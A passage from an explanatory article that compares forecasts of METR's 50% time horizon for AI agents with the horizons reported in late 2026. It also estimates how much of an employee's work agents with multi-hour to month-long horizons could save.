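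The METR staff forecasts come from an informal poll of 10 to 12 people. On average, they gave a 68% chance that the 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. It appears to have passed 32 hours already, but events with a 29% chance happen often enough that this hardly makes the forecast a bad one.

Cotra's forecast of 24 hours was the middle of a range, and she gave a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she writes that Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours only weeks after she made the forecast.

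The *AI 2027* scenario erred the other way. Naam points out that it had agents completing tasks that take people several months by now, and more than a year by the end of 2027. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's speed, but the gap in task length is much larger than those percentages suggest. A three-month task takes people about 500 hours, more than 12 times the reported horizon.

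This record favours the faster trend over the seven-month one, but less strongly than the table suggests. The early forecasts started from horizons measured on TH1.0, but the 40-hour figure comes from METR's November update. If overestimates of how long tasks take humans have doubled that figure, the true horizon is 20 hours, close to what METR's staff and Cotra expected. Kwa and colleagues' trend and Greenblatt's pace would still be too slow.

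The next projections will be harder to check. METR would need tasks well over a month long to confirm a one-month horizon, and Greenblatt doubts that anyone will have good benchmarks for horizons that long.

### What a month-long horizon would mean for a job

An agent with a 50% horizon of 167 hours would complete about half of the month-long tasks in METR's collection. But those tasks differ from ordinary work, so the agent might still be unable to do an employee's job for a month.

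The projected dates are also later if the starting point is real work. OpenAI's data on its researchers' tasks implied a 50% horizon of roughly 2.2 hours in October 2026. Even if that horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach a working month around September 2028 instead of April 2027.

On the other hand, an employer may not need an agent with a year-long horizon to save most of a year's labour. Suppose an employee's 2,000 hours of work consist of 500 separate four-hour tasks. With a constant hazard rate, an agent with a 40-hour horizon completes 93% of them. If the employee spends 20 minutes checking each task and four hours redoing each failure, she works about 300 hours a year, which saves 85% of her time. If the agent instead succeeds 46% of the time, the rate OpenAI reports for research tasks of two to four hours, she works about 1,250 hours and saves 38%.

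OpenAI's researchers seem to value that kind of help highly. When the company asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. They were comparing agents they supervise with colleagues they would lose, so the answer doesn't mean that unsupervised agents could replace 40% of the staff.

For jobs that can't be divided and checked so easily, the horizon would probably have to be much longer, and it may not be the right measure. Greenblatt's median guess was about two years between an 80% horizon of one month on benchmark tasks and full automation of research engineering. Kokotajlo expected a shorter gap. Greenblatt also thought horizons beyond that point would lose their clear meaning and become a worse guide to what AI can do in practice.

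The kind of task can matter more than its length. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt expects agents to have 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on fairly difficult software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. But he expects their 90% horizons on the same tasks to be only hours or days. A two-year horizon at 50% and a five-day horizon at 90% would differ by a factor of 100, compared with less than 7 if the hazard rate were constant. An employer could use such an agent to rewrite a huge program that already has thorough tests, but be unable to trust it with two weeks of unsupervised work.
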